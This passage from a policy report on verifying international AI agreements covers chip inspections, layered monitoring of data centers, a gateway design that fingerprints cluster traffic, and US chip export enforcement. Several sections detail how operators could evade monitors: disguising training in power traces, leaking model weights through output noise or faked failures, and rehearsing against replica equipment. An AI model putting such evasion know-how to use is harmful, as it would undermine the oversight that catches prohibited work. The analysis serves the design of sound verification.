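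The largest loss in the table is only 0.3 percent of the data center's monthly capacity and would cost $216,000. Interrupting a large job could cost much more. Meta used 16,384 GPUs to train Llama 3. If each tray removal stopped a job of that size for ten minutes, 300 removals would waste about 819,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.6 million. The operator could avoid most of this by moving its work to spare racks at planned pauses, as long as inspectors watched each rack from the moment they named it. Each team could occupy two racks at once, one with a tray being examined and one with a tray being tested, so ten teams would occupy at most 20 racks, or 2.9 percent of the GPUs.

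Baker compared the cost of inspecting AI chips worldwide with the cost of the IAEA's inspections in three ways.

- **Visits.** The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000, and fewer had advanced AI chips. At 11 visits a year, the schedule that gave a 90 percent chance of a visit in the earlier 76-day example, 2,900 visits would cover about 260 sites.
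- **Items examined.** By Baker's estimate, the IAEA checks about 165,000 seals and other items a year. If the world had 2.5 billion AI chips, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation that used 100,000 chips, and 580,000 for one that used 10,000.
- **Lost production.** Baker assumed that nuclear plants lose two days a year to inspections, which costs about 0.002 percent of world output. For AI chips the figure was 0.006 percent, on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that AI chips produced the whole of world output.

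Baker concluded that inspecting AI chips would cost less than the IAEA's work or roughly the same, but counted anything up to ten times as much as "roughly the same". The second comparison also treats checking a seal as equivalent to examining a chip. Fully examining each of 580,000 chips would take more than 2,600 inspectors. The third comparison assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Stopping a whole rack for five hours loses only 15 chip-days, but stopping the 16,384-GPU job for ten minutes loses 114. The third comparison is therefore valid only if operators can keep their large jobs running during an inspection.

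### What each method can reveal

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Each method misses different kinds of tampering.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Broken seals, replaced or added parts, traces of soldering | Anything inside the chip's package, and altered firmware |
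| X-ray | Hidden parts, drilling, added or missing connections | Changes to the microscopic circuits in the silicon |
| Electrical tests | Resistance, power use or timing that differs from the reference | Changes smaller than the normal variation between chips |
| Functional tests | Safeguards that no longer work | Changes that have no effect during the test |
| Destructive analysis | The circuits themselves, layer by layer | Tampering with chips that the laboratory did not destroy |

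*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) recommends visual inspection as a "first pass" before more invasive methods, but for the simpler task of checking whether a military drone contains AI chips. Functional tests go further because they try the safeguards directly. The SL5 standard would have buyers test a sample of accelerators on delivery, for example by checking that they refuse to run unsigned firmware. Inspectors could repeat these tests years later.

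The nondestructive methods are unlikely to find a change made to the circuits during manufacture. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory could find one by stripping a chip one layer at a time, scanning each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the result with the approved design. Chip companies already do this to investigate failures and patent disputes. But a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the work is slow. A laboratory could save time by stripping many copies to different depths and scanning all the layers at once. For a 100-layer design, this would destroy 100 chips, worth $3 million at the H100's price of $30,000 each. Scanning only the part that handles security would cost much less.

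Destroying a few chips can also make the other methods more reliable. If an X-ray shows an unfamiliar shadow, inspectors can't tell whether it is an added connection or a harmless difference between batches. Cutting open one such chip may show which it is for every chip with the same shadow. Destroying chips that passed the X-ray reveals less. If a laboratory destroyed 30 of them at random and found nothing wrong, as many as 10 percent of the rest could still be altered.

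Inspectors need a blind trial to find out how often an examination misses tampering. A skilled team would alter some chips using the best methods it could devise, then mix them with untouched chips of the same age. If the examiners found all of 59 altered chips, they could be 95 percent confident of detecting at least 95 percent of similar tampering. The trial would not measure how well they detect methods the team had not thought of.

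The detection rates in the earlier examples, such as 90 percent for a second examination, are assumptions that trials of this kind would have to replace. Baker thought that inspecting chips for tampering and checking that none had gone missing could together detect at least 90 percent of serious violations, but based this judgment largely on the record of nuclear inspections. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that verification still needed pilot programs and tests by skilled attackers. They suggested running pilots first, then inviting world-class attackers, perhaps from intelligence agencies, to test the systems before manufacturing at scale.

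### On site or in a neutral laboratory

Shavit would let inspectors examine chips either in the data center or at a neutral site. The data center makes more sense when several sampled chips are in one building. Shipping chips to a neutral site is feasible because servers are easy to remove, and a laboratory there can have better equipment than inspectors could carry into a data center.

Under Lenovo's instructions for returning a tray, staff seal it in a bag, apply a tamper label and strap its carton to a pallet that holds up to four. A sample of 300 trays would fill 75 pallets. If the trays were away for two weeks, the operator would lose about 403,000 GPU-hours, nearly four times the loss from full examinations on site with whole racks stopped. The operator could install spare trays, but the GPUs in 300 spares would cost $36 million at the H100's price.

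Shipping trays to a laboratory also makes it easier to substitute one for another, unless an inspector sees the tray leave a running rack. A camera could record the removal instead, but someone the inspectors trust has to install and check it. Examining trays in a laboratory also can't reveal unregistered chips elsewhere in the data center.

The two approaches work better together. Inspectors could examine the surfaces of all 300 trays on site and ship only the suspicious ones. In the earlier two-stage example, the first examination flagged about three chips for an honest operator and six for one that had altered 1 percent of its chips. Six trays fit on two pallets. If the inspectorate bought them, for about $720,000, again at the H100's price, the laboratory could cut the chips open and the operator would not have to worry about getting a sabotaged tray back. The inspectorate should also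 buy a few trays that looked normal, because the best tampering will not show on the surface.

### Secrets, sabotage and military sites

The operator's most valuable secret may be its models' weights. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Each GB200 tray has four 3.84-terabyte drives, so a single drive could hold the whole model. The GPUs' working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and technicians can take out the drives. Lenovo requires their removal before a customer returns a tray, and Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* includes instructions for replacing the data drives.

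Removing the drives could also remove evidence, because in Shavit's scheme the inspectors need the operator's stored copies of the weights to interpret the fingerprints on the chips. Both sides could instead seal the drives in a box that stays in the building.

Sabotage is harder to rule out. The SL5 standard is meant to protect against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and an inspector from a rival state might be part of such an operation. Under the standard, anyone who enters the most sensitive areas without an escort needs the highest level of vetting, and nobody may be there alone. Foreign inspectors would be very unlikely to pass that vetting, so they would need an escort throughout.

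A mixed team could let only the operator's technicians touch the equipment, while the inspectors direct them and watch from close by. The inspectors could bring two identical sets of X-ray machines and cameras. The operator would choose one set for the inspection and take the other apart to look for hidden devices.

Technicians should check the tray's drive slots before reinstalling it, because a spy could put a device in an empty one. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Part II* of the FlexHEG report that NVL72 trays have eight slots, some of which may be empty, and that Nvidia lets outside devices read a GPU's memory directly. They suggest putting an agreed monitoring device in a spare slot.

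The operator can limit what inspectors learn from a visual inspection by covering screens and neighboring racks, pointing the cameras only at the hardware, and reviewing the photographs before they leave the building. Mittelsteadt argued that inspecting hardware reveals less than inspecting software, because most design details are invisible to the naked eye. X-rays and electron microscopes can expose those details, so the methods that detect the most tampering also reveal the most about the chip's design. Those secrets belong to the chip's designer, which may not be a party to the agreement. A laboratory could release only its verdict, but a rival state would probably want its own experts present before it believed the verdict. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs, which would make disclosure less harmful.

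States may refuse to let inspectors near military data centers. Baker replies that they have already accepted worse. Nearly every country discloses where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. However, inspectors at those bases mostly made simple measurements and did not take the missiles apart. A closer equivalent for chips would be to bring the sampled trays to a room at the edge of the site. Inspectors could then examine registered chips without seeing the rest of the building, but they could not search it for unregistered ones.

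### Cameras between visits

An operator can start tampering with chips as soon as the inspectors leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips at each data center and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that the declared chips stay there. They think states could begin immediately because this requires access but no new technology. More generally, they argue that access can often substitute for on-chip safeguards that are not ready. Fairly small sites might need cameras too, since a developer could spread a prohibited run across many of them.

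Cameras at the loading doors would show chips leaving. Cameras facing the racks could also show tampering inside the building, because most physical attacks require someone to remove a tray. With a 5 percent annual failure rate, 50,000 GPUs would need about seven tray removals a day for repair. At four GPUs per tray, an operator altering 1,000 GPUs a day would add 250 removals. Altering 20 a day would add only five, which inspectors would notice only if they compared each removal with the repair records. The cameras would not show tampering done through a firmware flaw.

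Continuous monitoring also provides some oversight when visits stop. The United States and Russia suspended inspections under their New START nuclear treaty when the COVID-19 pandemic began, although the IAEA continued its own.

Newer racks will make trays easier for both inspectors and operators to open. In Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, a circuit board replaces most of the cables inside each tray, which Nvidia says makes the tray faster to assemble and easier to service. Tom's Hardware reports that the tray has only two cables and that robots can assemble it in five minutes. If simpler trays let an operator with 50,000 chips alter 4,000 a day instead of 1,000, the prohibited run in the earlier example would take about 64 days instead of 83. Inspectors would also spend less time on disassembly, but they would still have to wait for the tests.

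## Two designs that combine several independent checks

An operator might find a way to alter chips without leaving a mark and also forge the messages those chips send. Random inspections and remote checks would then both fail. Two designs therefore also add monitoring from outside the chips, because a chip doing secret work still uses electricity, exchanges data and needs someone to run it.

### The six layers

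Baker and colleagues assume that an operator declares its large computing clusters and the work they did. An inspector has to check four things: that the declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that the known data centers did no other work, and that no hidden data centers exist. The paper describes six "layers", each a set of similar methods that covers all four checks.

| Layer | How a tampered chip could come to light | Main weakness |
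|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Its signed record of work is missing or wrong | The operator may have defeated the features |
| Network taps | It exchanges data that no declared work explains | Seeing all the traffic between chips requires redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | It uses more power or time than the declared work needs | Small amounts of secret work fit within the margin of error |
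| Whistleblower programs | Someone who altered it, or noticed its secret work, reports this | The accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Their accounts conflict | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | An agency intercepts messages or recruits an insider | Other countries cannot easily check the agency's claims |

Power meters can show how many hours the chips were busy, and the inspector compares this total with the hours the declared work should have taken. Suppose 50,000 H100s are busy for a 30-day month, or 36 million chip-hours, and the operator declares training runs totaling 4.15 × 10^25 operations. At 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, those runs would take about 29 million chip-hours. The operator would have to explain the remaining 7 million, which is equivalent to about 10,000 chips working all month. The discrepancy gives the inspector a reason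 to visit but doesn't show which chips the operator altered. A meter on each rack could narrow the search.

The weak point is the assumed speed. According to Baker and colleagues, chips can run at below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their rated speed, depending on the work and the software. An operator that reaches 45 percent but reports only 40 can hide the work of one chip in nine. It would need about 15 months to finish a secret run of 10^26 operations with 50,000 chips, or 23 days with a million. If the inspector assumes 45 percent for everyone, an honest operator that reaches only 40 seems to be hiding work. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators reach the assumed speed.

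The pattern of power use over time can reveal more than the total. In most large training runs, the chips repeat the same step together, so their power use has a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used a power meter outside the chips to find that rhythm when an operator hid training inside declared inference (running a finished model for users). The best evasion in the study was to vary the amount of real work in each step. With this method, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model needed 93 percent more computation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a similar idea to the electric current that a single Nvidia H200 draws.

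Evading the meter can therefore make inspections more effective. If evasion increases the computation by 93 percent, a run that would take 58 days on 50,000 altered chips takes 112 days. If inspectors visit at random times, every 90 days on average, their chance of arriving during the run rises from 47 to 71 percent.

Network taps copy data as it passes between machines. A tap on each chip would capture the most, but the connections there carry terabytes per second and their designs are proprietary. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to modify, but tapping them would capture less of the work. A single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to store random samples or analyze the data immediately.

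### Checks that rely on people

Leading AI models have many contributors who might notice a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the names in three developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Tampering also requires accomplices such as specialists to find a flaw and technicians to open the machines. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, so inspectors might be able to give most of the leading ones a chance to report tampering.

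An employee cannot safely report by email if the operator controls their computer and phone. Under the paper's plan, the operator would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspector secures. Everyone would stay the same amount of time, so a long visit would not expose a whistleblower. Staff could also read the operator's declarations about their own work on a computer that both sides supervise. A technician who had removed 200 trays in a month could then see that the operator had declared only 20.

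In an earlier example, altering 1,000 chips a day took 125 technicians. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 72 percent. Altering 100 chips a day would take 13 technicians, and the chance would fall to 12 percent. A state would also choose people it trusted and might threaten them all, so the real chance could be much lower. Baker and colleagues expect these layers to weaken as AI takes over work that potential whistleblowers now do.

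### A design that distrusts every chip

Cankaya assumes that rival states will not trust each other's chips even after inspecting them. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya's system therefore records the data that enters and leaves a group of accelerators and later checks whether declared work can account for it, rather than trying to establish whether an accelerator has been sabotaged.

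*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes how the recording could work. With the later audit from Cankaya's system, the process has six steps.

1. Every data cable between the accelerators and the outside world passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway removes places where the operator could hide a message. It overwrites unused or freely chosen fields in the packets' headers and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no information. Both sides contribute to any random numbers it needs.
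3. The gateway calculates a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the contents of each group of packets. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. A glass splitter in the outgoing fiber gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator can check that the gateway sends correct hashes and nothing else.
5. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data and the settings it used.
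6. Isolated computers inside the data center repeat the work. One belongs to each side and one to a third party, and all have to agree before a verdict leaves the room.

Suppose a tampered chip reports approved firmware while it works on a prohibited model. If its results leave through the gateway, the operator cannot change their hashes afterward. To explain those hashes, the operator must find permitted work that would produce exactly the same data. If it cannot, the mismatch triggers an investigation, staged because a fault might also be the cause. Inspectors can therefore discover the violation without opening the chip's tray, even if the tampering left no mark on the chip.

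The gateway catches results as they leave, but it cannot detect secret work whose results stay inside. An operator could also hide results in ordinary answers to users. Repeating an AI model's calculations may not give exactly the same output, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could use these to leak about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 busy GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model of two terabytes would leak in less than five days. Exact repetition would prevent this kind of leak, and Cankaya has demonstrated it for a model with 4 billion parameters.

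An operator could also send messages by faking hardware failures, choosing when to cut off answers so that the timing encodes information. The paper uses the failure rate from the Llama 3 cluster to estimate that 200,000 GPUs could send about 1,000 bits a day without exceeding the normal failure rate. At that speed, the operator would need more than 40 million years to send out the two-terabyte model, but could send a short answer to an important question in a day.

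An operator could bypass the gateway by carrying a drive out or adding a radio transmitter. In Cankaya's system, guards and cameras watch who enters and which machines they touch, and sensors monitor for suspicious radio or sound signals. Optionally, the inspector could also fill the memory of a group of machines with random data and ask for random pieces back. If the data takes up all the space, no room remains for a hidden model. This check would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for drives.

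Inspectors would still visit, but they would mostly examine the cables, splitters and enclosures, which are much simpler than accelerators and fewer in number. For inference, each monitored group could contain a few hundred accelerators, so a data center with 50,000 would have perhaps 170 groups. Inspectors could check the connections of every group instead of relying on a sample. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data. The monitored group might have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle much faster connections.

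### How much protection layers add

If three independent layers each catch half of all violations, the chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so together they catch 87.5 percent. By the threshold for deterrence, a single layer deters an operator only if the operator's gain from cheating is smaller than its loss from exposure, while the three together deter it if the gain is less than seven times the loss.

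In the table, each layer misses half of all violations, and some of those misses come from a shared cause that defeats every layer at once. If all the misses came from that cause, the three layers together would catch only 50 percent of violations, the same as one layer. Most real cases lie between this and fully independent failures.

| Chance that a shared cause defeats every layer | Violations caught by three layers | Violations caught by six layers |
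|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 82% | 89% |
| 25% | 72% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If there is a 25 percent chance of a shared failure, doubling the number of layers adds only three percentage points, while removing the shared cause adds about 15 with the original three layers.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of three layers wrongly flags an honest operator 5 percent of the time, at least one will raise a false alarm 14 percent of the time. Requiring alarms from at least two layers cuts this to 0.7 percent but also cuts detection from 87.5 to 50 percent. It makes more sense to investigate after one alarm and require a second kind of evidence before imposing a penalty.

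Layers of checks protect only against the violations they cover. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If three layers catch 87.5 percent of secret work in known data centers, but the inspector would find only 30 percent of hidden data centers, the operator will build a hidden one. The chance of detection is then 30 percent, and a fourth layer in the known data centers would not raise it.

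### What could make several layers fail together

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". Several common causes could still defeat more than one:

- **One signing key.** Remote attestation, "all OK" signals and usage licenses look like three checks. If all three rely on the same private key in the chip, an operator that extracts the key can defeat them all.
- **One supplier.** A factory that sabotages the accelerators could also sabotage the taps or the computers that analyze their data. Cankaya would therefore build the auditing computers from separate supply chains, with as little common software as possible.
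- **One building.** The operator controls the rooms that contain the taps and meters. A hidden data cable gets around the taps, and a hidden power cable gets around the meters. The same guards and cameras have to prevent both.
- **One state controlling the staff.** Whistleblower programs and interviews rely on the same employees. A government that frightens them into silence weakens both layers, and may make recruiting informants harder too.
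- **One false record.** Inspectors compare both network data and power use with the work that the operator declared. A convincing forgery of that work could mislead both checks.

An operator that practices on replicas of the monitoring equipment may also know when it can defeat every layer. If it cheated only then, the equipment would rarely catch it, although the operator might have to wait years for an opportunity. The operator cannot test in the same way whether its employees would report it. This is a good reason to combine equipment with whistleblower programs, even if a program catches fewer violations in a test than another sensor would.

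### Are on-chip safeguards worth including?

Cankaya recommends giving very low priority to developing accelerators that two rival states could both trust. New chips take years to arrive, but Cankaya wants monitoring that states could install on existing machines within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 percent of the hardware's cost. Cankaya also says that researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

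Baker and colleagues agree that today's on-chip safeguards are probably not secure enough, but they think such safeguards could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. A chip's own firmware can record directly what the chip is doing, whereas taps and meters provide only indirect evidence. A small margin of error will matter more as better algorithms make smaller amounts of hidden computing dangerous. States could begin with the other layers and add chips with better safeguards later.

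On-chip safeguards can also work in data centers that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors can't attach a tap or meter in a hidden data center, but usage licenses could still restrict the chips there. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues would use licenses and also look for hidden data centers by tracking chips from the factory onward.

Even a weak safeguard can help if it is already in the chip. If it independently catches 20 percent of violations, adding it to the three layers above would raise detection from 87.5 to 90 percent. That gain may justify switching on the attestation Nvidia already offers, but it would hardly justify replacing millions of chips or delaying an agreement. Cankaya's design also leaves room for seals and hardware keys as extra protection, as long as nothing depends on them alone.

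### What nobody has built or tested

Baker and colleagues think operators will probably be able to get around the chip-based and outside monitoring layers until much more research is done. Nobody has a complete method for proving from network data that a cluster ran only the declared program. Inspectors also need better models of how much power and time a given job should take, tests for forged training records, and secure places to analyze the evidence. As of early 2025, researchers were doing little or no work on most of these problems. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state.

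The power studies show that some of this research has since begun, but the gateway is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, which is roughly 2,500 times too slow for one ordinary data center link. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at full speed, and the paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The paper does not address how to stop radio signals, messages sent through power lines or other routes around the gateway, although the design depends on blocking them all.

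Cankaya's larger system has more gaps. Nobody has built the traffic cleaner as fixed circuits without software, though a treaty would probably require that. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that a memory check over the network can tell one server's memory from another's. It is also unclear how to install and power the taps securely, or how a tap could raise an alarm that the operator could not block. Cankaya considers the account of possible attacks underdeveloped and has asked security specialists to find mistakes in it.

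## US chip export enforcement and the Chip Security Act

The United States restricts who may buy AI chips, checks on some buyers and prosecutes smugglers. It has limited exports of the most advanced chips to China and other countries since 2022. Nobody has yet built a system like Cankaya's, and US export enforcement is the closest existing equivalent to a regime that combines on-chip safeguards, inspections and penalties, although it mainly concerns where chips are and who holds them, not what they compute.

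The safeguards are the least developed part. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips go after the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), no other lawmaker had to approve this, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

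House Republicans published the text of the defense bill on December 8. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a Russian state news report, describes provisions that would cap chip shipments to China at half the volume sold to users in the United States and require license refusals for the most advanced chips. The report does not mention the Chip Security Act. The details below come from the version of the Act the committee passed in March, and the final wording may differ.

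### What the Act would require

The Act would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. One option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved address. A July 2025 congressional draft also lists periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States. A third option is a location signal from the chip itself. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and one is enough, so the law could take effect without any new feature in the chip.

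Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A chip that stops responding would trigger a report after a "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism. Exporters would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable, spoof or circumvent the mechanism. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for missed check-ins. But the reporting clause sets no penalty for tampering, so the consequences depend on existing export law.

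According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a block on use outside a set area). It therefore could not be used to mandate the chip-disabling enclosures and usage licenses described earlier. A chip diverted to China would keep working, so the scheme would rely entirely on detection and punishment.

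Congress has lengthened most of the deadlines since the first version:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Issue the rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
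| Require stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the president signs the Act this month, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030. By December 2030, accelerators exported in 2027 would have reached the end of the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume. Rehman wants the Commerce Department to move much faster.

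### Locating a chip by its reply time

The strictest option is a ping, in which a trusted server times a chip's signed reply. Each millisecond of reply time allows for at most 100 km between the server and the chip.

If a data center is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip's reply to a trusted server nearby in less than 19 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in China, because the closest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is roughly 1,900 km away. A chip in the city should manage this easily. In Hanoi, the Chinese border is less than 150 km away, so the reply would have to arrive in about 1.4 milliseconds, and delays from ordinary network equipment can use up that margin.

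Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles corresponds to a third of a millisecond of delay. Every delay in the chip or the network adds to the apparent distance, so the typical error will be larger and will always make the chip look farther away than it is.

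That makes false alarms easy to resolve by pinging the chip again. Each reply sets an upper limit on the chip's distance, and the fastest reply sets the tightest limit. If congestion delays 90 percent of replies from the Kuala Lumpur chip beyond 19 milliseconds, and the delays are independent, the chance that all 44 pings are too slow is about 1 percent. Few of the other checks in this literature improve so much with repetition. Repeated pings would not help a chip in China pass, though a device in Malaysia with a copy of its key could still answer in its place.

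GPS can locate a chip more precisely than signal timing can, but a smuggler can imitate satellite signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, favored timing for that reason and estimated that a scheme would cost less than $1 million.

CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips* compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Methods had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and geolocation by ping timing met all four requirements. The mail-in inspections that CNAS, Avellar and Grunewald favor did not meet the security requirement.

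The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios under varying conditions, comparing each method's cost with the number of diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations and still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

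The simulation is good evidence for using pings against smuggling, but much weaker evidence for using them against tampering in general, because it counted chips that had moved. A location check would not detect an operator altering a chip's activity log while leaving the chip in its rack.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions with him that the company could implement the measures. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that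 the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

The remark is weak evidence on its own because it was recalled from memory, but Nvidia's actions support it. On November 30, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can help locate chips. Nvidia gave no start date.

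The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible." Software that identifies which country a cooperative customer's chips are in is clearly feasible, since Nvidia already sells chips that can run it. Nobody has shown that the same software would withstand tampering by a smuggler with physical access to the chip. The bill avoids part of the industry's objection by requiring only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. This protects companies from impossible demands, but it lets the Commerce Department accept a paper certificate.

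Other critics doubt that location is worth knowing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and would send the same location ping in either case. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that a tracking mechanism could give attackers a way in, and objects that a must-pass defense bill leaves little room to debate it. The first criticism seems more serious for enforcement. A well-designed ping limits the security risk because it reveals little and cannot control the chip, but even a perfect ping cannot show who is renting the chip.

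### Audits on a known date

Rehman objects mainly to the word "periodic" because it does not require audits to be random or at short notice. A company could therefore move incriminating hardware out before the auditors arrive.

Smugglers have already exploited a version of this weakness. CNAS describes a case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, then kept them in a Malaysian data center until inspectors had seen them. After the inspection, the chips went to China. A second audit a year later would have found them missing, but by then the company might have had no staff, money or office. CNAS notes that setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while exposing one can take years.

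In this case pings work better than visits, because the chips would have stopped giving fast replies from Malaysia within days of leaving. Random audits would also help if they continued after the first one. If inspectors returned at random, every 90 days on average, they would have a 28 percent chance of visiting in the month after the chips left.

The labels that auditors rely on also need to be tamper-evident, so that removing them with warm air and reattaching them leaves a mark. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels on the dummy servers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

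The Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because a later treaty could use it.

### How many checks can BIS make?

In the early 2020s, BIS made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks (official visits to foreign buyers) a year, covering every kind of controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Its export control officers work from a few posts, including Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai and New Delhi. As recently as 2024, one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region through which many of the smuggled chips pass.

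Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month would be needed per million chips. For five million chips abroad, that would mean 4,200 inspections a year, about three times as many as BIS made for all goods in its busiest years. Inspectors would make fewer trips than that, because one visit can cover many chips in the same building. But the estimate is for finding missing chips, and opening machines to look for tampering would take far longer.

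BIS also uses trade data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in shipments they considered high-risk. By Dresher's logic, a check is worth more when the smuggler cannot see or count it.

A foreign government can refuse a check. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes trade with that buyer harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List, after which exporters need licenses they are unlikely to get. This policy is a working example of Shavit's proposal to treat refusal as a sign of guilt, but such a rule can be slow. In the earlier example, an operator altering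 1,000 chips a day finished a prohibited run in 76 days, well before the second 60-day period would end.

### Prosecutions, fines and delays

When an exporter reports a missing chip, or BIS discovers that one is missing, the agency can investigate, fine the company or cut off its access to American goods. It refers deliberate violations to the Justice Department. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil fine can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

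The government has used these powers. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes to smuggle AI chips, by CSET's count. They include:

- **Hao Global.** The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that this Texas company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.
- **Super Micro.** The co-founder's case, which began in March 2026, is the one with the dummy servers. The co-founder denies the charges.
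- **A case against two Americans and a Chinese national.** Prosecutors announced it on March 25, 2026. The Washington Examiner describes the goods as 600 chips worth $170 million, but at $283,000 each they sound more like servers with eight chips apiece.

Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The sales had ended in 2021. The Hao Global case was quicker, but it was still announced seven months after the last shipments. In that time, an operator with 50,000 chips could have completed three runs of 10^26 operations each.

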